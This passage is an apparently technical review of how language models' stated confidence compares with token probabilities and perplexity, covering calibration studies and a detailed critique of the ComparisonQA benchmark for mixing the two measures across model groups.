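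| Model | Mean score | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% |

Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 score within 1.5 percentage points of each other, but their mean confidence differs by 30 points. Anyone comparing only their confidence would wrongly infer a large difference in ability.

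Models also differed in how much they adjusted their stated confidence to the difficulty of the question. When the best achievable score fell by 10 points, Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence grew by about 10 points, so its stated confidence had hardly moved. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overconfidence grew by less than 1 point. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. Michael and colleagues prompted both groups to reason step by step on this test, so the difference may come from training or general ability rather than from reasoning before stating confidence.

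A model whose stated confidence stays at a fixed high level is most overconfident on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that small open-weight models answered 16–29% of questions correctly on a difficult test with ten options per question, while their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

Stated confidence can be informative even when its level is wrong. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote anonymous texts, without a list of candidates. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. This low cut-off therefore selected mostly correct answers from this model, but it could give quite different results with another.

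### What training does to the report

Models first learn to state confidence from human writing. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that they learn how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they express it. The paper does not test this claim. A preference for round numbers would fit it, since people round too. On LifeEval, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 gave round numbers in every reply, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them in 18% of its replies. However, imitation cannot be the full explanation, because Gemma's stated confidence helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

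Later training can raise the confidence a model states. If a reward includes the same bonus for sounding sure whether the reply is right or wrong, a model gets the most reward by always sounding sure. A reward that depends only on the answer does not correct this, because a right answer gets the same reward with "60%" as with "99%". Lee cites Xie and colleagues, who attribute overconfidence to reward-based training and find that training on example answers tends to produce better calibration.

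Miao and Ungar's averages are consistent with an effect of later training on stated confidence, though they do not isolate the effect of reward. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45–52% across four question sets, and the instruction-tuned version 87.8%. Qwen2.5 7B's average rose from 60–67% to 88.4%, but Mistral 7B's stayed about the same. The size of Llama's increase is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the base model's average on MMLU as 18.7% instead of 48.5%. Steering patterns from the base models still worked on the tuned ones, which suggests that tuning changed the level of stated confidence without removing the underlying direction.

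Developers can also train the report directly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, had a model answer a question and state a confidence from 0 to 100. They then adjusted the model to reduce the loss

loss = Σ qᵢ · (y − i/100)²

where qᵢ is the probability the model gives to writing the number i, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability η of being correct, always stating a confidence c gives an expected loss of

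η(1 − c)² + (1 − η)c² = (c − η)² + η(1 − η)

The second term does not depend on c, so the loss is lowest when c equals η. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, stating 70% gives an expected loss of 0.21 and stating 95% gives 0.27. The method requires only a record of whether each answer was right, whereas Cacioli's training of Gemma 3 4B required a target confidence.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that benchmark and four others:

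| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before | After | Average ECE on all five, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.439 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.287 |

Calibration improved on average for every model, including on benchmarks absent from the training, but by very different amounts. Qwen's ECE on school-level maths problems barely changed, from 0.131 before training to 0.130 after. The same stated percentage can therefore mean different things from different models, even after the same calibration training.

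## Both measures taken from the same model

A researcher with an open-weight model can read the token probabilities of an answer and ask the model how sure it is of that answer. Because the model's knowledge and the answer's correctness are the same for both measurements, any disagreement comes from the measures. This comparison is the most direct test of whether perplexity and verbalised confidence are interchangeable.

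### What would count as agreement

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, distinguish three properties. Two measures are associated if they rise and fall together from one answer to the next. They agree in magnitude if their values are close on a common scale. Calibration compares each measure with correctness instead of with the other measure.

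Suppose four answers have token scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Stated confidences of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% rank the answers in the same order but are 22.5 percentage points higher on average. Stated confidences of 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% have the same mean as the token scores but rank the answers in the opposite order. Two scores can also be equally well calibrated and still disagree. In the ten-question example at the start, scores B and C both had an ECE of 0 but differed on every answer.

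How closely the two measures must agree depends on the use. For discarding a model's least certain answers, they only need to rank the answers by certainty in the same order. Comparing the average perplexity of one group of models with the average stated confidence of another requires a conversion between the two measures that holds for every model involved.

### The older disagreement

Early comparisons of the two measures reached different conclusions, partly because they compared different things. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 70B Chat on short factual questions, and favoured verbalised confidence. They argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model's probabilities overconfident without necessarily making its stated confidence overconfident too. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4's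 expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.078 for the probability-based score and 0.024 for stated confidence. On the science questions of SciQ, the difference was small, with an ECE of 0.219 for the probability-based score and 0.201 for stated confidence. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered the ECE for stated confidence to 0.056.

Tian and colleagues calculated their probability-based score by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that agreed with the most common one, because most of the providers did not offer token probabilities. Their study therefore doesn't show that verbalised confidence beats perplexity. For Llama 2, the only open-weight model, verbalised confidence lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.151 to 0.071, but it was a worse guide to which answers to keep.

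Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, compared token probabilities with verbalised confidence and favoured token probabilities, especially for less common questions. They asked two open-weight models and two versions of GPT-3.5 for a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain". They also calculated the average negative logprob of the answer, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, and counted the model as certain if this average fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold that worked best on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest. They suggest that a model cannot consult the probabilities of its answer when it puts its confidence into words.

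The table shows how often each label matched whether the answer was correct. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows how often the label would match if every answer were given the same one.

| Model and questions | Stated label | Token label | Best fixed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 45.1% | 72.5% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Natural Questions | 52.5% | 67.4% | 57.7% |
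| GPT-3.5 Turbo, parents of celebrities | 62.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, children of those parents | 68.0% | 88.2% | 86.8% |

The questions about children are less common, because texts more often name a celebrity's parents than describe a little-known person as the parent of a celebrity. On these questions, the token label's lead over the stated label grew from 14.7 to 20.2 points. But GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 13.2% of them correctly, so calling every answer uncertain would have done almost as well as the token label. The tuned threshold let the token measure adapt to that low accuracy, which the stated label could not do. This explains much of the wider margin, though not the whole result, since Ni and colleagues also found that token scores, with no threshold applied, generally correlated better with correctness than stated confidence did.

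In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) tested whether the two measures agree with each other. They gave six models multiple-choice questions and divided the probability of the chosen answer letter by the total probability of all the answer letters. In a second prompt, they attributed the answer to "a language model" and asked for a certainty rating on a six-step scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". They argued that the test matters because users who rely on a model's stated confidence need it to match the model's internal state.

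The study compared the two measures using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For GPT-4, it was between 0.35 and 0.47 on the five question sets. For the open-weight Zephyr 7B, it ranged from −0.14 to 0.15. Even for GPT-4, the two measures sometimes differed sharply. Asked where someone met a best friend from kindergarten, it answered "school" with a token-based confidence of 0.99, then rated the answer "not certain", which counts as 0.2.

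These results are consistent, since a stated confidence can have a lower ECE than a sampled frequency, rank answers less well than perplexity and correlate moderately with an answer letter's probability. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the measurement method, a researcher has to keep the answers fixed and change only the method.

### One answer in several contexts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took both measures from each of five open-weight, instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B. The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU (four subjects only). Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset has 734 to 1,155 answers.

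Each model received the prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration*, which requests a short guess and the probability that it is correct. The reply supplied both the answer and the verbalised confidence. Kim and Kang then fixed the answer, its stated confidence and its label as right or wrong, and computed the answer's token score in different scoring contexts. In one context the model saw only the bare question before the answer. In another it saw the original prompt, the one that had produced the answer. The averages over the 20 settings were:

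| | Bare question | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC of token score | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of verbalised confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| ECE of token score | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| ECE of verbalised confidence | 0.433 | 0.433 |

A token score of 0.149 corresponds to a perplexity of 6.7, and a score of 0.732 to a perplexity of 1.4. The models and their answers were the same in both cases. On average, verbalised confidence ranked the answers better than token scores computed after a bare question, but worse than those computed in the original prompt.

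A change of scale cannot explain the rise in AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a correct answer scores 0.10 and a wrong one 0.20, multiplying both by four gives 0.40 and 0.80, and the wrong answer still scores higher, as it would after any conversion that preserves order. AUROC can rise only if some correct answers move up in the ranking relative to wrong ones, even if only to a tie. The token score's AUROC rose in all 20 settings, so the context changed which answers looked more certain than others.

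The token score's calibration, by contrast, changed a lot between the two contexts. Its average ECE was almost the same in both only because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. The scores were mostly too low after a bare question and too high in every setting in the original prompt. Suppose, to simplify, that every answer has a token score of 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 in the original prompt, and a stated confidence of 0.85. If the model is right 70% of the time, the token score is off by 0.55 after a bare question and 0.03 in the original prompt, while the stated confidence is off by 0.15, so the better measure depends on the context. If the model is right 30% of the time, the token score is off by 0.15 and 0.43 and the stated confidence by 0.55, so the token score is better in both contexts.

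The measure with the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 settings, and statistical intervals supported all 8 changes. The measure with the better AUROC also changed in 8 settings with that level of support, and in 5 more by point estimate alone. The ECE difference between the measures changed by an average of 0.287, nearly as large as the average difference after a bare question (0.304). A published finding that one measure is better calibrated can therefore depend on a detail that a reader may not notice.

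### Why the context matters

Most of the effect came from the instruction to answer briefly. Kim and Kang added the parts of the original prompt one at a time, always with "Guess:" just before the answer. With the question alone, the token score's average AUROC was 0.611. It rose to 0.719 when the prompt asked only for a short guess, and to 0.759 with the rest of the output format. Adding the request for a probability left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.757 but raised the mean token score from 0.663 to 0.732. The request therefore changed the level of the scores but hardly affected their order.

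The effect of answer format, described earlier, probably explains this. After a bare question, a chat model may be unlikely to reply with "Canberra" alone. This effect varies between questions and can mask differences in how strongly the model favours the answer. Asking the model to be brief removes much of it.

An answer also tends to have a high token score in the context that produced it, because the model favours tokens that are probable in that context. Kim and Kang generated a second set of answers with a prompt that did not mention confidence. The two sets had nearly the same average token score when scored after a bare question. The answers generated with the original prompt scored 0.187 higher than the second set when both were scored in that prompt.

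The bare question is a demanding baseline, and the problem is smaller with a more sensible one. Switching from a prompt that asks only for a short answer to the original prompt changed the difference between the measures by 0.113 under ECE and 0.050 under AUROC, and no change in which measure did better had statistical support. When the models saw lettered options and replied with a letter, four of the five showed little effect on ECE. The exception was Qwen3.5 9B, with changes of 0.148 on MMLU and 0.343 on SciQ. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, including Qwen2.5 72B, but smaller and less consistent in base models.

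The comparison also depends on which answer is scored and how strictly answers are marked. Computing the token score on the benchmark's reference answer instead of the model's own lowered the mean in the original prompt from 0.732 to 0.273. The stated confidence still described the model's answer, so the two numbers no longer referred to the same answer. A stricter rule for marking answers correct changed the ECE difference by 0.181 after a bare question but by only 0.005 in the original prompt. A recalibration fitted in one context did not carry over to the other.

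These findings help explain the older disagreement. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published comparisons and found that some, such as Ni and colleagues, measured the probability-based score under a prompt that asks for confidence, while others, such as Kumar and colleagues, used a prompt that does not. Some of the studies do not state the prompt context.

### Stated confidence in a supplied answer

The wording of an answer affects verbalised confidence as well. Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, for example "USA" and "United States". Replacing the first listed alias with the dataset's main form raised stated confidence by 0.114 on average, and by 0.152 where the two strings differed, although both forms were correct.

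Replacing a plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised verbalised confidence by only 0.056 across the four datasets. Another model had given the wrong answers to the same questions. The correct answer received less confidence than the wrong one in 22% of the pairs, and the same confidence in 46%. Answers taken from unrelated questions received an average confidence of only 18%, so the ratings did depend on the answer being rated.

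The 0.114 effect of spelling was measured only on TriviaQA, so the fairest comparison is within that dataset. There, the main form of the correct answer received 0.074 more confidence than a wrong answer, which is still less than the effect of spelling. When the first alias was used as the correct answer, the wrong answer received 0.019 more confidence. The main form matched 77% of the models' own correct answers, compared with 18% for the alias. The models' confidence may therefore have reflected how closely an answer resembled what they would have written.

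This weak separation is compatible with an AUROC of 0.702 because the two results involve different comparisons. The AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a model can do well by stating lower confidence on harder questions. The supplied answers test whether the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. They also came mostly from hard questions, because a question was included only if another model had failed it. Even so, much of the information in stated confidence may be about the question rather than the particular answer.

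### Agreement across more models

Studies of other models also find that the two measures agree only weakly on individual answers, although their averages over groups of answers agree more closely. Zhang and colleagues took both measures from 30 models of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. Within each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.135 on average. Between the averages for each combination, it was 0.483. Ni and colleagues found the same pattern for GPT-3.5 Turbo on Natural Questions, where the rank correlation was 0.22 over individual answers and 0.95 over ten groups sorted by token score.

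The correlation is weak partly because both measures can have a narrow range. If a model states 90% or 95% for almost everything and its token probabilities are also close to 1, there is little variation to correlate. Zhang and colleagues found that when stated confidence varied more, it correlated more strongly with token probability but also differed more from it in value. Adding praise, criticism or irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened the correlation. Instructing the model to reflect its internal probabilities made no significant difference.

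The two measures can correlate weakly and still be related inside the model. Kumaran and colleagues predicted Gemma's stated confidence from its activations, and the same activations explained a further 45 percentage points of the variance in its token-based confidence, beyond what stated confidence explained. Each measure seems to capture only part of a richer internal state.

Differences in level matter most when comparing groups of models. Karmakar and Chatterjee applied both measures to the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. For the small instruction-tuned models they tested, stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 points higher than first-token probability. ECE was also worse for stated confidence in every model, for example 0.783 against 0.497 for Gemma 3 4B. If a benchmark scored one copy of such a model by token probability and another by stated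 confidence, the second would look 25 to 60 points more certain, even though the copies are identical.

No fixed correction would remove this difference. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence averaged 91% for correct answers and 81% for wrong ones. Stated confidence was therefore roughly 70 points above the mean token score after a bare question, but less than 20 points above it in the original prompt. A single model could produce both the perplexity of 7 and the stated confidence of 85% imagined earlier for two groups of models.

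Which measure performs better varies between studies. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) reports consistently better calibration from token probabilities in preliminary tests on multiple-choice questions. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro with one prompt and found that hedging words, scored by another model, did better than either stated numbers or inverse perplexity. They computed perplexity over the whole response, including brief reasoning, whose predictable tokens could have diluted the uncertainty about the answer. In small models, hedging also had an unintended advantage because the scoring model tended to rate replies that ignored the instructions as uncertain, and many of those replies were wrong.

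### Models that read images

The pattern extends to models that take images as well as text. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, tested five open-weight models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on six sets of multiple-choice questions about images. For each question they took the probability of the option's letter, normalised over all the options, and asked the model to state a probability for each option. Both scores refer to the option with the highest token probability. Four of their results cover every possible combination of winners:

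| Model and test | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, MMBench | 0.044 | 0.376 | 0.904 | 0.459 |
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.913 | 0.697 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6, MMMU-Pro | 0.265 | 0.372 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| InternVL2.5 4B, MMMU-Pro | 0.395 | 0.284 | 0.316 | 0.777 |

In the full results, token probability ranked the answers better than stated confidence for all seven models on the three general tests (MMBench, MMStar and ConBench). On the same tests, stated confidence had the lower ECE for both OpenAI models, while token probability had the lower ECE in 13 of the 15 comparisons for open-weight models. On MMMU-Pro, which covers difficult professional subjects, stated confidence ranked the answers better for most of the open-weight models.

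GPT-4o's token ECE of 0.549 on AI2D, a test about diagrams, probably reflects a measurement fault, though Dang and colleagues cite it as a sign that calibration breaks down on complex tasks. Their other figures imply that the option GPT-4o gave the highest token probability was right only about 21% of the time, compared with more than 75% for each open-weight model. An error in matching tokens to options would explain this better than a failure of GPT-4o's confidence.

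Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found a wider gap between the two measures in Qwen2-VL 2B, which was asked to identify 100 dishes from photographs of varying quality. Its stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. On clear photographs the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for average token probability, but both figures depend on a single wrong answer because the model was 99% accurate. The photographs with strong glare are better evidence because the model made 13 errors on them, and the AUROCs were 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for token probability. In very dark photographs accuracy fell to 22%, while stated confidence dropped by only 3 points and token probability by 6. Both measures can therefore miss the same failure, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee that either is right.

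### API-only models and long answers

Researchers outside the company can compare the two measures on an API-only model only if the provider returns token probabilities, or did so at the time. The API-only models in the comparisons above are versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Sampling repeated answers, as Tian and colleagues did, gives a probability-based score, but it measures how stable the answers are rather than the perplexity of one of them. Kim and Kang's experiment involves scoring a fixed answer in a context that did not produce it, which in practice requires open weights.

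Results from open-weight models may also not hold for the strongest API-only models. Kumar and colleagues found the closest agreement in GPT-4, the most capable model they tested, which might suggest that the measures converge as models improve. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that the correlation rose with model size only among base models. Among instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what companies offer through an API, it levelled off or fell.

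Long answers remain largely untested. Kim and Kang limited replies to 32 tokens, and their models did not reason before answering. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it unsettled what "confidence" or "correctness" should refer to in open-ended text. Suppose a model writes ten factual claims, nine of them true, and states 90% confidence. That figure is accurate if it means the share of claims that are true, but badly overconfident if it means the chance that the whole answer is correct. Perplexity averages over every token, including those that make no claim.

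## A benchmark that gave each group of models its own measure

ComparisonQA, a benchmark of factual knowledge from late 2024, used perplexity for 14 open-weight models and a self-reported percentage for two API-only models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *COMPARISONQA*, published both sets of scores in one table, so readers can check what would happen if they treated them as a single measure. The models are now old, but researchers still divide the measures this way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes token-based measures as the main approach in recent work and verbalised confidence as the typical one for closed models. It avoids mixing the two by focusing on open models.

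### Paired questions about common and rare entities

In earlier benchmarks, models did worse on questions about obscure people, places and things. Those questions might also have been harder in other ways, so Zong and colleagues built pairs of questions that differ only in the entity they name. Each pair fills the same gap in a question with two names from the same category, one common and one rare. They judged how common an entity is by how many relationships it has in DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. The common entities average about 628 relationships and the rare ones 76.

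For each pair of entities, GPT-4o mini used DBpedia's descriptions to write a shared question, a correct answer for each entity and a misleading answer for each. These four answers are the options for both versions of the question. As an invented example, "Which subject is [university] best known for?" might have the options engineering, medicine, law and music, with engineering correct for the common university and medicine for the rare one. Three postgraduate students checked 200 pairs and judged 95.5% of them sound for both entities. The full benchmark has 283,455 pairs, of which 28,348 form the test set.

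The design works well for accuracy. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct correctly answered 80.1% of the common questions and 70.0% of the rare ones, while GPT-4o correctly answered 93.9% and 85.8%. All four figures are shares of correct answers, so they can be compared between models and between common and rare questions.

### Why the measures differ

For the open-weight models, Zong and colleagues combined each question with its correct answer, left out the other options and computed the perplexity of the resulting statement. They asked the GPT-4o models to state their uncertainty as a percentage.

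One reason was that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave no score in 18.5% of its replies when they asked for one. The problem would probably have been worse for the eight base models on their list. Another reason was earlier evidence that perplexity works well on multiple-choice questions, for which they cite Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. However, that benchmark computes perplexity on the model's own output, so its results do not directly support computing perplexity on a correct statement that someone else supplies.

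Despite these two reasons, Zong and colleagues could have used one measure for both groups. With GPT-4o's logprobs, they could have computed a token-based score of each model's own answer. They could not have used the perplexity of a fixed statement, the measure they chose for the open-weight models, in both groups.

Because its two uncertainty measures differ, *ComparisonQA* compares uncertainty only between common and rare questions, separately within each setting. According to the README for HKUST-KnowComp's released code, one script computes perplexity for open-weight models and a separate folder handles the proprietary ones. The results table, however, puts both measures in one column headed "Unc.", with an arrow indicating that lower is better.

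### Reading the column as one scale

A reader who ignored the rule would reach opposite conclusions from different rows of the table. These are the averages over common and rare questions:

| Model and prompt | Published uncertainty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no examples | 73.01 | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with examples | 21.56 | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 22.58 | 89.8% |
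| GPT-4o, with examples | 37.11 | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 14.38 | 88.9% |

Without examples, GPT-4o would seem much more certain than Llama, but with examples it would seem less certain, even though the examples changed each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Adding examples lowered the perplexity of all 14 open-weight models in the study and raised the stated uncertainty of both OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Zong and colleagues suggest that examples reduce uncertainty because they contain something familiar to the models. That might explain the lower perplexities, but it doesn't explain why the OpenAI models' stated uncertainty rose.

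ComparisonQA-Hard is a subset of 81,136 difficult questions about rare entities. Phi-3.5 mini, a small open-weight model, had a perplexity of 12.42 and answered 31.9% of the test questions correctly. GPT-4o stated an average uncertainty of 54.66% and answered 70.0% correctly. If both uncertainty figures were on one scale, Phi-3.5 mini would be more than four times as certain as GPT-4o, with less than half its accuracy. The accuracy comparison also needs some caution, because Zong and colleagues chose the subset partly by keeping questions that at least three of six open-weight models had answered wrongly, and those six included Phi-3.5 mini but not GPT-4o.

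Even the open-weight models do not share a common perplexity scale. Without examples, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a perplexity of 97.48 and an accuracy of 74.9%, while its base version had a perplexity of 67.94 and an accuracy of 59.9%. In all five such pairs in the benchmark, the instruction-tuned version was more accurate and had the higher perplexity. Its perplexity may be higher because a bare statement is unlike a chat assistant's usual reply.

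Vocabulary size may matter as well. Phi-3.5 mini and the two Mistral models, which have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, had the lowest perplexities without examples, between 33.81 and 55.41. The two Gemma 2 models, with about 256,000 tokens, had the highest, at 168.16 and 173.49. The Llama and Falcon models fell between these groups in both vocabulary size and perplexity. Falcon 7B had a perplexity of 77.63, close to the 73.01 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but answered only 18.1% of the questions correctly.

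When given no examples, models with lower perplexity tended to be somewhat more accurate. The rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy over the 14 models, calculated from the published averages, is −0.42, which is far too weak for inferring one model's knowledge from its perplexity.

### What the examples probably did to perplexity

The effect of examples on perplexity is so regular that it probably comes from how perplexity is calculated. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, adding examples shrank the perplexity gap between common and rare questions from 28.08 (58.97 against 87.05) to 1.85 (20.63 against 22.48). The accuracy gap barely changed, going from 10.1 points to 10.7.

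If the program averaged the logprobs of the four examples in the prompt along with those of the statement being tested, and all five texts were about the same length, only about a fifth of the gap in log-perplexity would remain. The examples are identical for every question, so they add nothing to the gap, but they make up four fifths of the tokens.

The published averages fit this closely. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the gap in log-perplexity is 0.389 without examples and 0.086 with them, so 22% of the gap remains. Across all 14 open-weight models, the remaining share is between 18% and 22%. If the examples had only made the models more familiar with the task, the effect would probably have varied more from model to model.

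This is an inference from averages, and the README does not specify which tokens the perplexity script includes. The table also has small faults. It lists Llama 3 8B's rise in perplexity as 6.11, but the two averages differ by 27.21. Its perplexities with examples are identical for Falcon 7B and the instruction-tuned version, which suggests a copying error.

If the inference is right, a perplexity of 21.56 mostly measures how predictable four fixed examples are. That would also explain why, when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy on rare questions fell from 69.1% on the full test set to 27.1% on the hard subset, its perplexity rose only from 22.48 to 23.77.

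### Several differences at once

Perplexity and stated uncertainty differ in their units, and in ComparisonQA they also refer to different things:

| | Open-weight models | GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Perplexity, from 1 upwards | Percentage, from 0 to 100 |
| Source of the number | Probabilities of a fixed text | Text the model writes |
| Answer concerned | The correct answer | The model's own answer |
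| Other options visible | No | Yes |

The paper defines uncertainty in terms of the question and the correct answer, without the three wrong options. Its prompt for the GPT-4o models does not match this definition, because it includes all four options and asks the model about the answer it chooses.

The difference matters most when a model is wrong. Suppose a model is highly confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Its uncertainty should be high when measured by the perplexity of the statement that Canberra is the capital, because the model assigns that statement a low probability. But the model would report low uncertainty if asked about its own answer. The same error therefore counts as high uncertainty in one group of models and low uncertainty in the other.

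Zong and colleagues classify wrong answers with low uncertainty as confident mistakes. That description fits GPT-4o. For an open-weight model, however, low perplexity means that the model assigned a fairly high probability to the correct statement and still chose another option, which is closer to the opposite of a confident mistake.

### One difference and two unknowns

A simple way to state the problem is to split each score into two parts:

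score = knowledge effect + measure effect

The knowledge effect is the part that depends on what the model knows, and the measure effect is the part that depends on how researchers took the score. The difference between an open-weight model and an API-only one is then

difference = (K₁ − K₂) + (M₁ − M₂)

where K₁ and K₂ are the knowledge effects of the two models, M₁ is the effect of using perplexity and M₂ the effect of using a stated percentage. Without examples, the difference between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-4o is 73.01 − 22.58 = 50.43. A knowledge difference of 50.43 and a measure difference of 0 would produce this result. So would 0 and 50.43, or −30 and 80.43. The data give no reason to prefer any of these.

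Testing more models does not help, because each additional open-weight model adds one score and one unknown, its own knowledge effect, and M₁ is still part of every score in that group. In a regression, the variable for the measure would be identical to the variable for the group, so no statistical method could estimate their effects separately. To separate them without further assumptions, researchers would have to test at least some models with both measures.

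A reader also cannot correct for the different measures by subtracting a fixed amount. With examples in the prompt, the difference between the same two models is 21.56 − 37.11 = −15.55. If the examples left both models' knowledge unchanged, as the steady accuracies suggest, the effect of using different measures must have shifted by about 66 points between the two prompts. The equation also adds effects as if perplexities and percentages had the same unit.

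A later study applied one kind of measure to both groups. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, asked GPT-4o and smaller open-weight models for stated scores on several benchmarks, including ComparisonQA. They asked separately for uncertainty about the question as a whole and confidence in the specific answer, and defined both terms in the prompts. Their results on ComparisonQA include:

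| Model | Score requested | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Uncertainty | 90.9% | 0.089 | 0.772 |
| GPT-4o | Confidence | 92.0% | 0.036 | 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Uncertainty | 69.7% | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Confidence | 69.7% | 0.195 | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Uncertainty | 52.2% | 0.331 | 0.586 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Confidence | 52.4% | 0.326 | 0.598 |

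In this study, the groups can be meaningfully compared. GPT-4o's stated confidence scores were better calibrated than those of either open-weight model and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The study also weakens the argument based on missing replies, at least for models trained to follow instructions.

It cannot fix the original comparison, because it has no perplexities to compare with the stated scores. It also gives reason to doubt that uncertainty is just the reverse of confidence. GPT-4o's ECE fell by more than half when the prompt asked for confidence in the answer instead of uncertainty about the question. Across the models, confidence did better on multiple-choice questions, while uncertainty was better calibrated on open-ended ones.

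### The second round

ComparisonQA also uses uncertainty to decide which answers to test again, so the difference in measures affects accuracy. After the first round, Zong and colleagues compare the uncertainty of each answer with that model's mean. They retest correct answers with uncertainty above the mean and wrong answers with uncertainty below it, and accept the other results without retesting.

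In the retest, the model sees the four options as separate statements and judges whether each is true or false. It gets credit for the question only if all four judgments are right. A correct first answer can therefore become a failure, and a wrong one can become a success. With examples in the prompt, the results for three of the models were:

| Model | Common, first round | Common, after retest | Rare, first round | Rare, after retest |
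|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 79.7% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.8% | 71.0% | 72.8% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 25.5% |

Averaged over common and rare questions, GPT-4o lost 37.6 points and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 10.8. The abstract in HKUST-KnowComp's README calls GPT-4o "even the worst under this measurement". The abstract of the published version, *ComparisonQA* (2025), names GPT-4o only as one of the models with poor robustness on rare knowledge. In the revised manuscript's results, GPT-4o had the lowest final accuracy on rare questions but the highest on common ones, and three models had a lower average over both.

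These accuracies look comparable because they are all percentages of correct answers. But Zong and colleagues selected the retested answers by perplexity in one group of models and by stated uncertainty in the other, which indirectly breaks their own rule. The loss in accuracy can be written as

loss = c · r · f − w · s · g

Here c is the share of questions the model first answered correctly, r is the fraction of those it had to answer again, and f is the fraction of those retests it failed. Similarly, w is the share of questions it first answered incorrectly, s is the fraction of those it had to answer again, and g is the fraction of those retests it passed.

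Suppose two models have identical knowledge. Both answer 90% of the questions correctly in the first round and would fail 60% of retests. The first model's measure marks 80% of its correct answers as uncertain, while the second model's measure marks 30%. Ignoring gains from wrong answers, the first model loses 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 43 percentage points, and the second loses about 16.

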